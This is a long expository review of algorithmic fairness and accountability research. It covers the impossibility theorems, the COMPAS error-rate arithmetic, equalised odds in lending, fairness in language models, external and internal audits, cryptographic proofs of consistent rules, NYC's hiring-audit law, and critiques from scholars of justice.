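FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Chouldechova (2017) published this equation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, the last two terms are the same for both, so if their base rates differ, their false positive rates must differ too. Suppose the base rates are 50% and 30%, precision is 60% in both groups, and the score misses 40% of reoffenders in both.

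| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged in total | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 0.40 | 120/700 = 0.17 |

Among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group B, even though the score is equally precise for both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders in each.

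Every way of closing this gap has a drawback. To bring group A's false positive rate down to 0.17 at the same precision, the score could correctly flag only about 129 of the group's 500 reoffenders instead of 300. Raising group B's rate to 0.40 is impossible at this precision, because even if the score flagged all 300 reoffenders there, it would wrongly flag only 200 of the 700 people who did not reoffend, a rate of 0.29. A third option is to accept unequal precision. If both groups had a false positive rate of 0.17 and a false negative rate of 0.4, a flag would be right 78% of the time in group A and 60% of the time in group B. A judge who knew this would have a reason to take the same flag more seriously for people from group A.

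In the Florida data, COMPAS had an overall precision of 61% and a false negative rate of 37%. If both rates had been the same for Black and white defendants, the formula gives false positive rates of about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The real figures were 45% and 23%, so most of the gap follows from the difference in base rates. That doesn't make the score fair, but it means Northpointe could not have removed the gap without giving up something else that people reasonably want.

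Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They worked with probability scores instead of yes-or-no flags and set three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** of the people in either group who receive a score of 70%, about 70% reoffend.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
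- **Balance for the negative class:** people who don't reoffend also have the same average score in both groups.

A short argument shows why these conditions conflict. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate, p. If reoffenders have an average score of *x* and everyone else has an average score of *y*, then p = p*x* + (1 − p)*y*, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = *y*/(1 − *x*). The two balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups, so the base rates must be the same too.

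There are two exceptions. The groups may have equal base rates, or prediction may be perfect, in which case *x* is 1, *y* is 0 and the rearranged equation no longer works. For yes-or-no flags, the second exception is slightly wider, because a system that never wrongly flags anyone can still meet every condition if it misses the same share of reoffenders in each group. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that human decision-makers who estimate risks are under the same constraint.

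### The price of equal errors

If a bank or court cannot meet every fairness criterion at once, it has to choose among them. Hardt and colleagues chose equal error rates. Their main criterion, equalised odds, requires the decision to be independent of group membership among people with the same true outcome, so false positive and false negative rates must each be equal across groups. A weaker version, equal opportunity, applies this requirement only to people whose true outcome is favourable. In lending, people who would repay must have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to.

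Unlike demographic parity, both criteria allow a perfectly accurate model. Neither requires retraining, because a bank can take an existing score and choose a different threshold for each group. Equalised odds usually also requires some random approvals, because one threshold per group can't make both error rates match across groups. The bank sets two thresholds for a group, approves everyone above the higher one, and approves those in between with a fixed probability.

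Hardt and colleagues tried this on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with default defined as a debt at least 90 days overdue. They assumed a lender that makes money on groups of borrowers in which at least 82% do not default, and compared its profits under different rules:

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
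| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With a single threshold for everybody, Black people who would not default were much less likely to get a loan than white people who would not. Equal opportunity removed that gap and cost the lender about a quarter as much as demographic parity. Equalised odds cost more than equal opportunity because the lender had to classify every group as inaccurately as the group it predicted worst. Hardt and colleagues saw some merit in this, since a lender that bears the cost of its poor predictions has a reason to improve them.

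The percentages come from a simplified model of one lender, so they are a poor guide to what a real bank would lose. Separate thresholds also require the bank to use race when it makes the decision, which many American lenders believe the law forbids.

Hardt and colleagues also proved a limit on their own method. They described two imaginary lenders. One uses a detail such as the language applicants speak at home, which helps predict repayment only because it reveals their group. The other uses income, which directly determines whether people repay and happens to differ between groups. Most people would judge these lenders differently. But Hardt and colleagues showed that scores, groups and outcomes could be distributed identically in both cases, so a test that uses only those three things must produce the same result for both lenders. They therefore recommended treating a failed test as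 a reason to investigate, not as proof of discrimination.

### A problem that researchers could share

All these results appeared within about five months of the COMPAS story. Chouldechova first posted her paper in October 2016, the same month as Hardt and colleagues, and a group led by Sam Corbett-Davies reached much the same conclusion as she did. In 1971, Darlington had proved that a similar conflict arises in psychological tests, but the new results influenced research much more.

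Fairness became a research agenda partly because researchers now had something definite to work on. Before 2016, they could each choose a definition of fairness and report success by it. Afterwards, anyone who proposed a method had to say which criterion it met and what it gave up. ProPublica had also published its data, so researchers could test their methods on the same defendants and compare how much accuracy each method lost.

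The number of papers fits this account. Hort and colleagues collected 341 papers on reducing bias in classifiers for tabular data, with between 3 and 7 a year from 2009 to 2016, then 20 in 2017 and 46 in 2018. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* credits the COMPAS story with helping to drive this interest, but the story was probably not the only cause. Machine learning as a whole was growing fast, and two White House reports, in 2014 and 2016, had already warned about discrimination in automated decisions.

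The agenda also favoured work on improving models over work on whether to use them. Of the 341 papers, 212 changed how a model learns, 123 changed its training data and 56 adjusted a finished model, with some doing more than one. Publishing a comparison of error rates is much easier than finding out whether a county should score defendants at all, and researchers on justice later objected to this narrow focus.

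### Getting close to fair

The impossibility result rules out exact equality, which few people would insist on. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed a small difference between groups and found many models that came close to equalizing precision, false positive rates and false negative rates at once, even when base rates differed moderately. They confirmed this on five real datasets.

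This result is compatible with the earlier proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that their three conditions conflict even in approximate form, although the two seem to contradict each other. The proof shows only that a system close to meeting all three conditions must also be close to one of the exceptions, and how close depends on the numbers.

Groups A and B again have base rates of 50% and 30%, but each measure may now differ between them by up to 5 percentage points. If precision and recall both lie between 60% and 65% in each group, the false positive rates must differ by nearly 14 points, which exceeds the 5-point limit. A better score might have a precision of 85% in group A and 80% in group B, and recall of 70% and 75%. The false positive rates would then be about 12% and 8%, and every difference would be within the limit.

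So a more accurate model can largely avoid the conflict, but a mediocre one like COMPAS cannot. ProPublica found that, given one person who reoffended and one who did not, COMPAS ranked them correctly only about 64% of the time. The choice of limit also matters, because a gap between 12% and 8% still makes a wrong flag about one and a half times as likely in one group as in the other.

Most criteria also assume just two groups. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, list 20 measures and mark only three as able to handle several protected characteristics at once. A model could treat women and men equally, and Black and white people equally, and still treat Black women badly. One could check every combination, but the groups quickly become tiny. Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic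 Fairness* that fixed limits then raise false alarms about small groups and can miss real disparities in large ones. Ferrara proposes a statistical test that adapts to the size of the group and indicates when there are too few people to draw a conclusion.

### When there is no decision to equalise

Every fairness criterion so far needs a decision and an outcome to compare it with. When a language model helps someone write a letter or plan a career, there is often no decision about the user and no later event that shows whether the answer was correct.

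Researchers first encountered this problem in word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. According to *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that embeddings trained on news articles completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". This stereotype harms someone only if another system uses the embeddings, for example to rank job applicants.

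Some language systems make decisions. A filter that removes toxic comments either flags a comment or doesn't, so researchers can check whether it wrongly flags one group's language more often. The old criteria also apply if a bank asks a chatbot to score loan applications, but not to most of what a chatbot writes. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2025), Anthis, Lum and colleagues reviewed the main technical definitions of fairness and concluded that each one either makes no sense for a general-purpose model or is infeasible because there are too many possible groups, uses and kinds of data to check.

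One response is to look at refusals, since helping some people and turning others away is at least a kind of decision. For everyday questions, refusals no longer reveal much. Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, put 30 requests for career advice to GPT-4 and LLaMA-3.1-70B. They repeated each request with eight descriptions of the user, such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional", changed nothing else, and found that neither model refused anyone.

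They then compared the wording of the answers. To measure hedging, they counted words such as "might" and "could" per 100 words. GPT-4 hedged significantly more with younger men, while LLaMA's answers varied more in how positive they sounded.

It is hard to know how much these differences matter. Each model answered each version of a request only once, in only about 120 to 150 words, so one extra "might" changes the hedging score by about 0.7. Word counts cannot show whether the advice was worse, and cautious advice is sometimes better. Both models were also well behind the best available when the experiment was run at the end of 2025.

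The design itself is good. William Evans used it at St George's when he changed an applicant's sex and race and ran the program again. It also seems to avoid the difficulty that held back Dwork and colleagues, because two requests that differ only in the user's identity look like an obvious case of similar people who deserve similar treatment.

But identity is sometimes relevant to a good answer. An immigrant who asks about changing jobs may need to hear about visa rules, which a chatbot that gave everyone identical advice would leave out. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) tested whether ten models could recognise when a difference between groups matters. They used about 16,000 questions on subjects such as the American military draft, which applies to men but not to women, and found that common methods for reducing bias can make models worse at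 this.

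## How did accountability become a research subject of its own?

Lawyers and journalists were working on accountability for automated decisions before most computer scientists took it up. The law professor Danielle Citron published *Technological Due Process* in 2008, the same year as the first paper on discrimination-aware data mining, and drew many of her examples from welfare offices. Researchers have since developed audits, cryptographic proofs and standard documents that can show well what a system does, but they have had less success in holding anyone responsible for it.

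### Welfare rules in code

American agencies make general rules, which the public can usually comment on in draft. They also apply those rules to individuals, who have a right to notice and a hearing. Citron argued that automated systems combine the two jobs without the safeguards of either. Programmers routinely changed rules while translating them into code, so they made policy without the authority to do so. In Colorado, they put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system between 2004 and 2007.

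Anyone who lost benefits because of such an error would have struggled to prove it. The systems in Colorado and Texas kept no audit trail (a record of the facts and rules behind each step of a decision), and hearing officers tended to presume the computer was right. An expert witness could have explained the software, but US courts weigh the cost of an extra safeguard against its benefit. Deciphering a system is expensive from the start, while the benefit of correcting it builds up over many later cases. Citron wanted agencies to build audit trails into their systems, test and publish their code, and make hearing officers explain why they relied on a computer's decision.

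Welfare claimants already had what Bovens calls a forum, the hearing, and Citron's proposals would have provided something to examine there. People scored by private companies often have no forum. Citron and Pasquale (2014) therefore argued in *The Scored Society* that regulators should be able to test scoring systems, and that individuals should have a real chance to challenge a bad score.

### Testing a system from outside

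Nicholas Diakopoulos, a computer scientist who studies journalism, suggested in 2014 that reporters could investigate algorithms much as they investigate other powerful institutions. His report *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting* describes how reporters who can't see an algorithm's code can vary its inputs and record its outputs. The *Wall Street Journal* had used this method in 2012 to find that the website of Staples, an office-supplies chain, showed different prices to different people. The price seemed to depend on how far a customer lived from a rival's shop. Customers in poorer areas tended to see the higher prices, but the method couldn't show whether anyone at Staples had intended that.

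Social scientists had an older version of the same idea. To test for discrimination, they sent pairs of people who differed only in race or sex to the same landlord or car dealer and compared the results. Christian Sandvig and three colleagues adapted these audit studies to online platforms in *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), which sets out five designs:

- **Code audit:** researchers read the program itself.
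- **Noninvasive user audit:** they ask ordinary users what they did and saw.
- **Scraping audit:** they send a platform many automated queries and record the answers.
- **Sock puppet audit:** they create fake users who differ in one respect.
- **Collaborative audit:** they recruit real people to run the tests.

Sock puppets most closely resemble the paired testers, and they make it easiest to establish what caused a difference. But they usually break a website's terms of use, which researchers feared was a crime under US computer-fraud law. Sandvig and others sued the government over this in 2016, and in 2020 a federal judge ruled that breaking such terms is not in itself a crime under that law. Code audits don't involve breaking these terms, but they need the company's consent, and the code may reveal little about a model that learned its rule from data.

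Maranke Wieringa's 2020 review found 242 articles on algorithmic accountability from 2008 to 2018. It organised them using Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can question and judge it. In these terms, an outside audit produces an account without help from the actor, which is the company being audited. The company does not have to respond, and the forum is whoever reads the results.

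### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

Jamila can't learn from an outside audit whether the bank applied its usual rule to her or made an exception. Publishing the code wouldn't settle this either, because the bank could publish one program and run another. There can also be good reasons for secrecy. Tax cheats could avoid an inspection if they knew exactly what triggers one, and other borrowers don't want Jamila to see their finances.

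*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposed two tools from cryptography. The first, a commitment, works like a sealed envelope. The bank runs its rule and a secret key through a mathematical function and publishes the short string of characters that results. Nobody can work out the rule from the string, and the bank can't later produce a different rule that matches it.

The second tool, a zero-knowledge proof, lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ann has a red ball and a green ball, and Ben, who is colour-blind, thinks they are identical. Ben hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ann then tells him whether he swapped them. They do this 20 times. If the balls were identical, Ann would have less than one chance in a million of being right every time. If she is, Ben is convinced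 that the balls differ, but he never learns which one is red.

The bank could combine the tools as follows:

1. Before it accepts any applications, it publishes a commitment A to its decision rule.
2. When it decides on Jamila's application, it publishes a commitment B to her data and a commitment C to the decision.
3. It also publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the rule in A, applied to the data in B, gives the decision in C.
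4. Anyone can check the proof. If every applicant's proof refers to the same A, the bank used one rule for all of them and chose it before it saw their data.
5. If Jamila sues, a court can order the bank to reveal the rule and the keys, and check that they match what it published.

In symbols, the bank proves that it knows a rule *R*, data *x*, a decision *d* and three keys such that

A = Com(R, k₁), B = Com(x, k₂), C = Com(d, k₃) and R(x) = d,

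where Com is the function that makes commitments. The public sees only A, B, C and the proof.

Decisions that involve chance must also be repeatable so that someone can check them. Kroll and colleagues give the example of the US diversity visa lottery, which grants about 50,000 residence permits a year. Its software took fresh random numbers from the computer each time, so nobody could rerun a draw to check it. Some applicants suspected favouritism, and in the 2012 lottery programming errors led the government to announce incorrect results. Kroll and colleagues propose calculating every random choice from a single starting number, called a seed. Several parties who don't trust each other can each contribute to the seed, so that no one controls it, and an inspector who knows the seed can repeat the draw exactly.

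All this proves what the paper calls procedural regularity, which means that the bank or agency applied an announced or committed rule consistently. The rule may still be a bad one. The admissions program at St George's penalised women and ethnic minorities consistently, so it could have met this standard. Kroll and colleagues point out that the same tools can prove some other properties, for example that a decision would have been the same if the applicant's sex were reversed. The St George's program would have failed that test, but a rule that used a stand-in for sex could pass it.

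The proof also doesn't show that the data is accurate. If the bank recorded Jamila's income incorrectly, it could still prove that it applied its rule to the figure it recorded. Lottery officials could add invented applicants and give any places they win to friends, which is technically hard to rule out. If the bank's rule is a trained model, the proof shows that the bank used the same model for everyone, but not how it trained the model. Later researchers built proofs of the training itself, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes as a first step because they covered only logistic regression, a fairly simple kind of model.

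So a commitment gives a forum unusually reliable evidence, but someone still has to create the forum. If no court orders the bank to open the envelope, Jamila knows that the bank applied the same secret rule to her as to everyone else, but not why it refused her.

### Seeing is not the same as holding to account

Kroll and colleagues doubted transparency mainly for technical reasons. In *Seeing without Knowing* (first published in 2016), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued that transparency can fail even when the technical problems are solved.

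Their most important argument is about power. Exposing people who don't fear shame or punishment changes little, and it may make the public more cynical. Disclosure also tends to leave the work to individuals, who must find the information, understand it and have a better alternative. Jamila gains little if the bank fully describes its model but every other lender uses the same one. An institution can also hide a damaging fact by releasing so much material that nobody finds it.

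Ananny and Crawford also questioned whether a system has a single "inside" to examine. A loan decision, for example, depends on the model, but also on the staff who read the score, the firm that sold the data and the managers who set the threshold. They wanted people to look across the whole system and ask who has the power to change it.

This is a strong argument that transparency isn't sufficient for accountability, but transparency is still necessary, because a forum can't judge a system without information about it. ProPublica, for example, could calculate the error rates of COMPAS only because it obtained the scores under Florida's public records law.

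### Faces and patients

Two audits had unusually clear effects, and they depended on very different kinds of access.

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify a face as male or female. Existing collections of test photographs contained mostly light-skinned people, about 80% in one and 86% in another. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and sorted them by sex and by a dermatologist's scale of skin type. The programs were right 88% to 94% of the time overall, but they misclassified 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women and less than 1% of lighter-skinned men.

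Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, about 15 months after the original, and added two companies that the first audit had not named. They reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
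| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies in the first audit had all improved a lot, while the other two, Amazon and Kairos, were about as bad as those three had been a year earlier. This is good evidence that the audit made a difference, although Amazon and Kairos may have differed from the others in other ways. The three companies could also have tuned their programs to this kind of photograph.

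Journalists, customers and other researchers acted as an informal forum, and the only penalty was embarrassment. Amazon disputed the findings. The audit also measured only errors, and a more accurate face classifier may be worse for the people it is used on.

Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues had much better access for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). They obtained the inputs, scores and later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large American hospital, which used a commercial risk score to choose patients for a programme of extra care. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help.

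This happened because the developers had used future medical costs as a measure of need. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they had worse access to care. The score predicted costs about equally well for both races, so it would have passed a test like Cleary's that used costs as the measure of success. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the gap in health would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

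The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Together they tried a new score that predicted a mixture of health and costs, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. An outsider using sock puppets could not have worked this out, because it required knowing both what the model predicted and how ill the patients turned out to be. But the manufacturer cooperated by choice, and the researchers could not have forced it to change anything if it had refused.

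### Documents from inside the company

Other researchers tried to make developers explain their systems before anyone complained. In 2018, Gebru and colleagues proposed *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowing the idea from electronics, where components come with a sheet describing their limits. A datasheet records why someone collected a dataset, who is in it, whether they consented, and which uses to avoid. *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, published by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues in 2019, does something similar for trained models. A card for the bank's model would state its intended use and report its error rates separately for groups such as older women, so that another lender could see whether the model suited its own customers.

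Model cards became common, but developers can leave out whatever they like. In a 2024 study of 32,111 cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Weixin Liang and colleagues found that developers filled in the section on training most often. They were least likely to fill in the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation, although critics would most want to read the last two.

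In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji and colleagues, several of them at Google, designed an internal audit that uses both kinds of document. It has five stages:

1. **Scoping:** auditors decide what the system is for and whom it could harm.
2. **Mapping:** they identify everyone involved and interview staff about how the system came about.
3. **Artifact collection:** they gather model cards, datasheets and other records, and note what is missing.
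4. **Testing:** they try to make the system fail, and rank each failure by how likely and how serious it is.
5. **Reflection:** they compare the results with the company's stated principles, and write a plan to fix the problems or recommend abandoning the product.

The second stage addresses Nissenbaum's problem of many hands in practice by recording who made each choice. Internal auditors can also see training data and unreleased products, and can stop a harmful system before it reaches anyone. But their employer is both the actor and the forum. It chooses what they examine, decides what to do about the findings and can keep the report secret. Raji and colleagues acknowledged this conflict of interest and presented internal audits as a complement to external ones.

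### When the law requires an audit

Researchers have studied audit methods much more than what audits achieve. Birhane and colleagues, in *AI auditing* (2024), reviewed audits by academics, journalists, regulators, law firms and others, and found that only some led to the accountability the auditors wanted. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) highlights the review's examples from outside universities, which often ended in sanctions, such as the UK data regulator's fine on TikTok for misusing children's data. A regulator starts with a legal question and can punish, whereas an academic may measure a disparity without deciding who should act on it or how. The review also warned of "audit-washing", in which a company uses an audit to look accountable.

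New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to make commercial companies commission and publish bias audits of algorithms. Since July 2023, employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and racial group. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US agencies have used a four-fifths rule of thumb, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests disparate impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

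For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues recruited 155 students to search for employers' audit reports and notices as a job applicant would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

Most of the other employers may have done nothing illegal. The law covers only tools whose score is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor or overrules a human conclusion. Employers judge for themselves whether this applies, and two employers could use identical software while only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers who replied to the study's questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because someone who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law or never had to follow it.

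The published results look suspiciously good, with only 9 of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed people in the audit industry, who said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, break the rule. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Not publishing makes financial sense, because the maximum fine for a single continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone win a discrimination lawsuit for much more.

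For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, although over 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Many audits also lacked information on some applicants' sex or race, which can easily change the result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9, but the auditor has left out 20 rejected applicants whose sex is unknown. If all 20 were women, the tool selected 45 of 120 women, and the ratio falls to 0.75.

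Even a careful auditor has to make many choices that the law leaves open. Cen and Alur note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the city's rules don't specify how auditors should gain access to a tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Most employers rent their tools, so they often can't give an auditor access to the underlying model or its training data. The vendor can, but the law places no duty on it.

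Local Law 144 therefore falls short on almost every part of Bovens's definition. It puts the duty on employers who may not understand the tool, requires an account with large gaps, and leaves job applicants to judge that account without any right to sue under the law. It penalizes only failures to audit, publish or notify, not the use of a biased tool. Fair-lending examiners, who need no complaint to visit a bank, were in a far stronger position.

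### Enforcement since 2025

The city's own enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The law relies on complaints, but 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the department.

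The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and watching demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. It has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, more staff and a new research division, and has made algorithmic decisions one of its early priorities, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees, though the study won't close the gaps in the original law.

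Elsewhere in the United States, AI laws vary by state and city. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes states and cities acting on their own because there is no comprehensive national law on AI. A bad impact ratio is also less likely to lead to federal enforcement, because in April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact law. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact cases.

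In *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, Chien, Zink and Chen (2025) searched legal databases and government websites and found 15 US lawsuits, settlements and complaints to regulators that made a serious claim of algorithmic discrimination. Several led to real changes. After the Justice Department accused Meta of discriminating in how it delivered housing advertisements, the company agreed to stop using characteristics such as race and sex to target them. The fine was only $115,054, the legal maximum. In another case, the tutoring company iTutor settled an allegation that its recruitment software rejected women over 55 and men over 60.

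The iTutor case hardly needed research on fairness, because the alleged rule was so simple. Harder cases do, and Chien and colleagues identify five problems on which existing research gives investigators too little help:

- finding an alternative model that is equally accurate and less discriminatory;
- tracing bias that passes from one algorithm to another;
- measuring disparate impact in a way that fits the law;
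- investigating a system when its owner controls the information;
- dealing with missing data on race, sex and other protected characteristics.

The first is especially useful to a plaintiff, who can often win a disparate-impact case by showing that the company had a less discriminatory option. Some lenders already search for such options, but a rejected applicant usually can't, because the lender holds the data and the model. Academic papers often assume that researchers have both and know everyone's race and sex.

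Fifteen cases are too few to show how often discrimination leads to legal action, and the search would have missed disputes settled privately. Most of the better-known cases also ended in settlements, so courts have rarely ruled on what counts as adequate evidence.

One lawsuit could help hold software vendors accountable. Derek Mobley says that more than 100 employers rejected him after he applied through Workday's software. He sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it doesn't make hiring decisions, but in July 2024 a federal judge allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

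## What did research on justice add, and what did it object to?

Researchers on justice shifted attention from a model's outputs to the institutions that use it and the history behind its data. Many also doubted that fairer models would do much good. In February 2018, at the first FAccT conference, Buolamwini and Gebru presented their audit of face classifiers and described how companies had since improved their programs. Benthall recalls in *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018* that some people saw a victory, while others found it hard to celebrate a better tool for automated surveillance. Benthall thought the conference was full of well-meaning people looking for "technical band-aids" for systemic problems, and suggested adding a J for justice to its name.

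In Jamila's case, a researcher on justice might ask why women in her district have so little credit history, who profits from selling the score, and why so much of her life depends on it.

### Search engines, welfare offices and hospitals

Three books on race, class and automation brought this approach to a wide audience. Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) examined the explicit and degrading results that Google returned for the search "black girls". The usual fairness criteria don't fit this case, just as they don't fit most of what a chatbot writes. Hoffmann (2019), in *Where fairness fails*, adds that a company can repay lost money, but an apology or a small change to the software does little to remedy an attack on someone's dignity.

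Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018) examines three systems used in public services. Indiana automated its welfare eligibility decisions, which badly harmed some of its poorest residents. Los Angeles ranked homeless people to decide who would get scarce housing. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, predicted child abuse and neglect with a model that exposed poor families to far more scrutiny than others. Eubanks sees all three as new versions of an old habit of sorting the poor into deserving and undeserving.

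A better ranking can't add housing in Los Angeles, but it may help people argue for more. Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019) note in *Roles for Computing in Social Change* that the mayor's 2016 strategy on homelessness drew on the ranking system, and that more money for low-income housing followed.

Ruha Benjamin, who wrote *Race After Technology* (2019), also commented on the hospital risk score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. According to *Precision justice*, Benjamin wanted tools that evaluate how institutions produce risk, so that the public can hold those institutions accountable. Correcting the score would not explain why Black patients were sicker.

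### Data, design and colonial history

Linnet Taylor's article *What Is Data Justice?* (2017) is about how people are made visible, represented and treated because of the data they produce. For example, India's Aadhaar identity system uses fingerprints and iris scans, and a labourer with worn fingerprints may struggle to claim food rations because the system fails to recognise her. A test of error rates would detect that problem, but not that a neighbour whom the system does recognise can't easily avoid leaving a record when collecting rations.

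Lina Dencik, Arne Hintz and Jonathan Cable had used the term "data justice" a year earlier, after interviewing British activists about mass surveillance. Many of the activists left the subject to digital rights specialists. Dencik and colleagues wanted campaigners on poverty or the environment to treat surveillance as part of their own cause.

Sasha Costanza-Chock's work on design justice starts with airport body scanners. An officer presses a button for male or female, and the scanner compares the passenger's body with a norm for that sex, so it tends to flag trans passengers for a search. More training data wouldn't solve this, because the officer would still have to choose between two sexes. Costanza-Chock wants the people burdened by a design to lead the design work.

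Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, mention the same scanners but trace such harms to colonial history. They use "coloniality" to mean patterns of power that outlast colonial rule, and they find these patterns in automated decisions, low-paid data labelling, the testing of unfinished systems, AI policy and international development.

Mohamed and colleagues' example of testing is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that tried out its tools on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017. It chose these countries partly because their data protection laws were weaker than Britain's, and it meant to use the tools later in American and British elections. Nigeria fits that sequence better than Kenya, since the firm had already worked on the 2016 American campaign. Weak laws alone could explain the choice of country. Colonial history helps more to explain why the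 firm's conduct caused an international scandal only after it affected Western democracies, a question Mohamed and colleagues also raise. They warn, too, that decolonial theory can reduce people's lives to crude oppositions such as "West and the rest".

Abeba Birhane's relational ethics is the most philosophical of these approaches. Birhane and Cummins (2019) set out an early form of it in *Algorithmic Injustices*. *Five views on the foundations of data science* summarises one of its main points, that people who try to "fix" bias assume there is a single correct answer. *Understanding AI and power* places Birhane beside Mhlambi, who uses the African philosophy of Ubu-Ntu to argue that community and shared humanity make someone a person.

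Suppose Jamila has borrowed for years from a savings club run by her relatives, who help each other through bad months. Her reliability as a borrower depends partly on them, which a score built from her own bank records would miss. Birhane would start with the experience of people like Jamila instead of a better estimate of her risk. St Johns, in a critical reply titled *Against Relationality*, describes this approach as an attack on a Western rationalism that gives harmful systems a "veneer of objectivity". One difficulty with Birhane's approach is that the people affected may disagree. The bank's depositors also have a stake in who gets a loan, and listening to everyone doesn't settle whose claim should take priority.

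### Harm without a culprit

Much of this work draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Young imagines Sandy, a single mother who must leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. Sandy can't find an affordable flat near her job, and she can't pay the deposit on the one she finds elsewhere. Her landlord, her employer and the letting agents all follow normal rules, yet she may become homeless. Young calls this structural injustice, in which many people's ordinary actions combine to put a large group at risk of deprivation or domination while others gain opportunities. She argues that everyone who takes part in the process shares a responsibility to change it, even if nobody is to blame.

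A similar thing happened to English school pupils in 2020, when the pandemic stopped their A-level exams. The exam regulator adjusted the grades teachers had given, using a model that relied heavily on each school's past results. An excellent pupil at a school with poor results could therefore get a lower grade, although nobody intended to harm her. According to *Precision justice*, many analysts saw structural injustice as the root cause.

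Not everyone accepts that such a model is biased. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes a bank whose algorithm approves fewer loans for an ethnic minority, but only because discrimination at school, at work and in housing has left its members less likely to repay. People disagree about whether this is bias, as they do about the Black applicant refused for a lower income. The article argues against imposing an egalitarian definition of bias on those who reject it.

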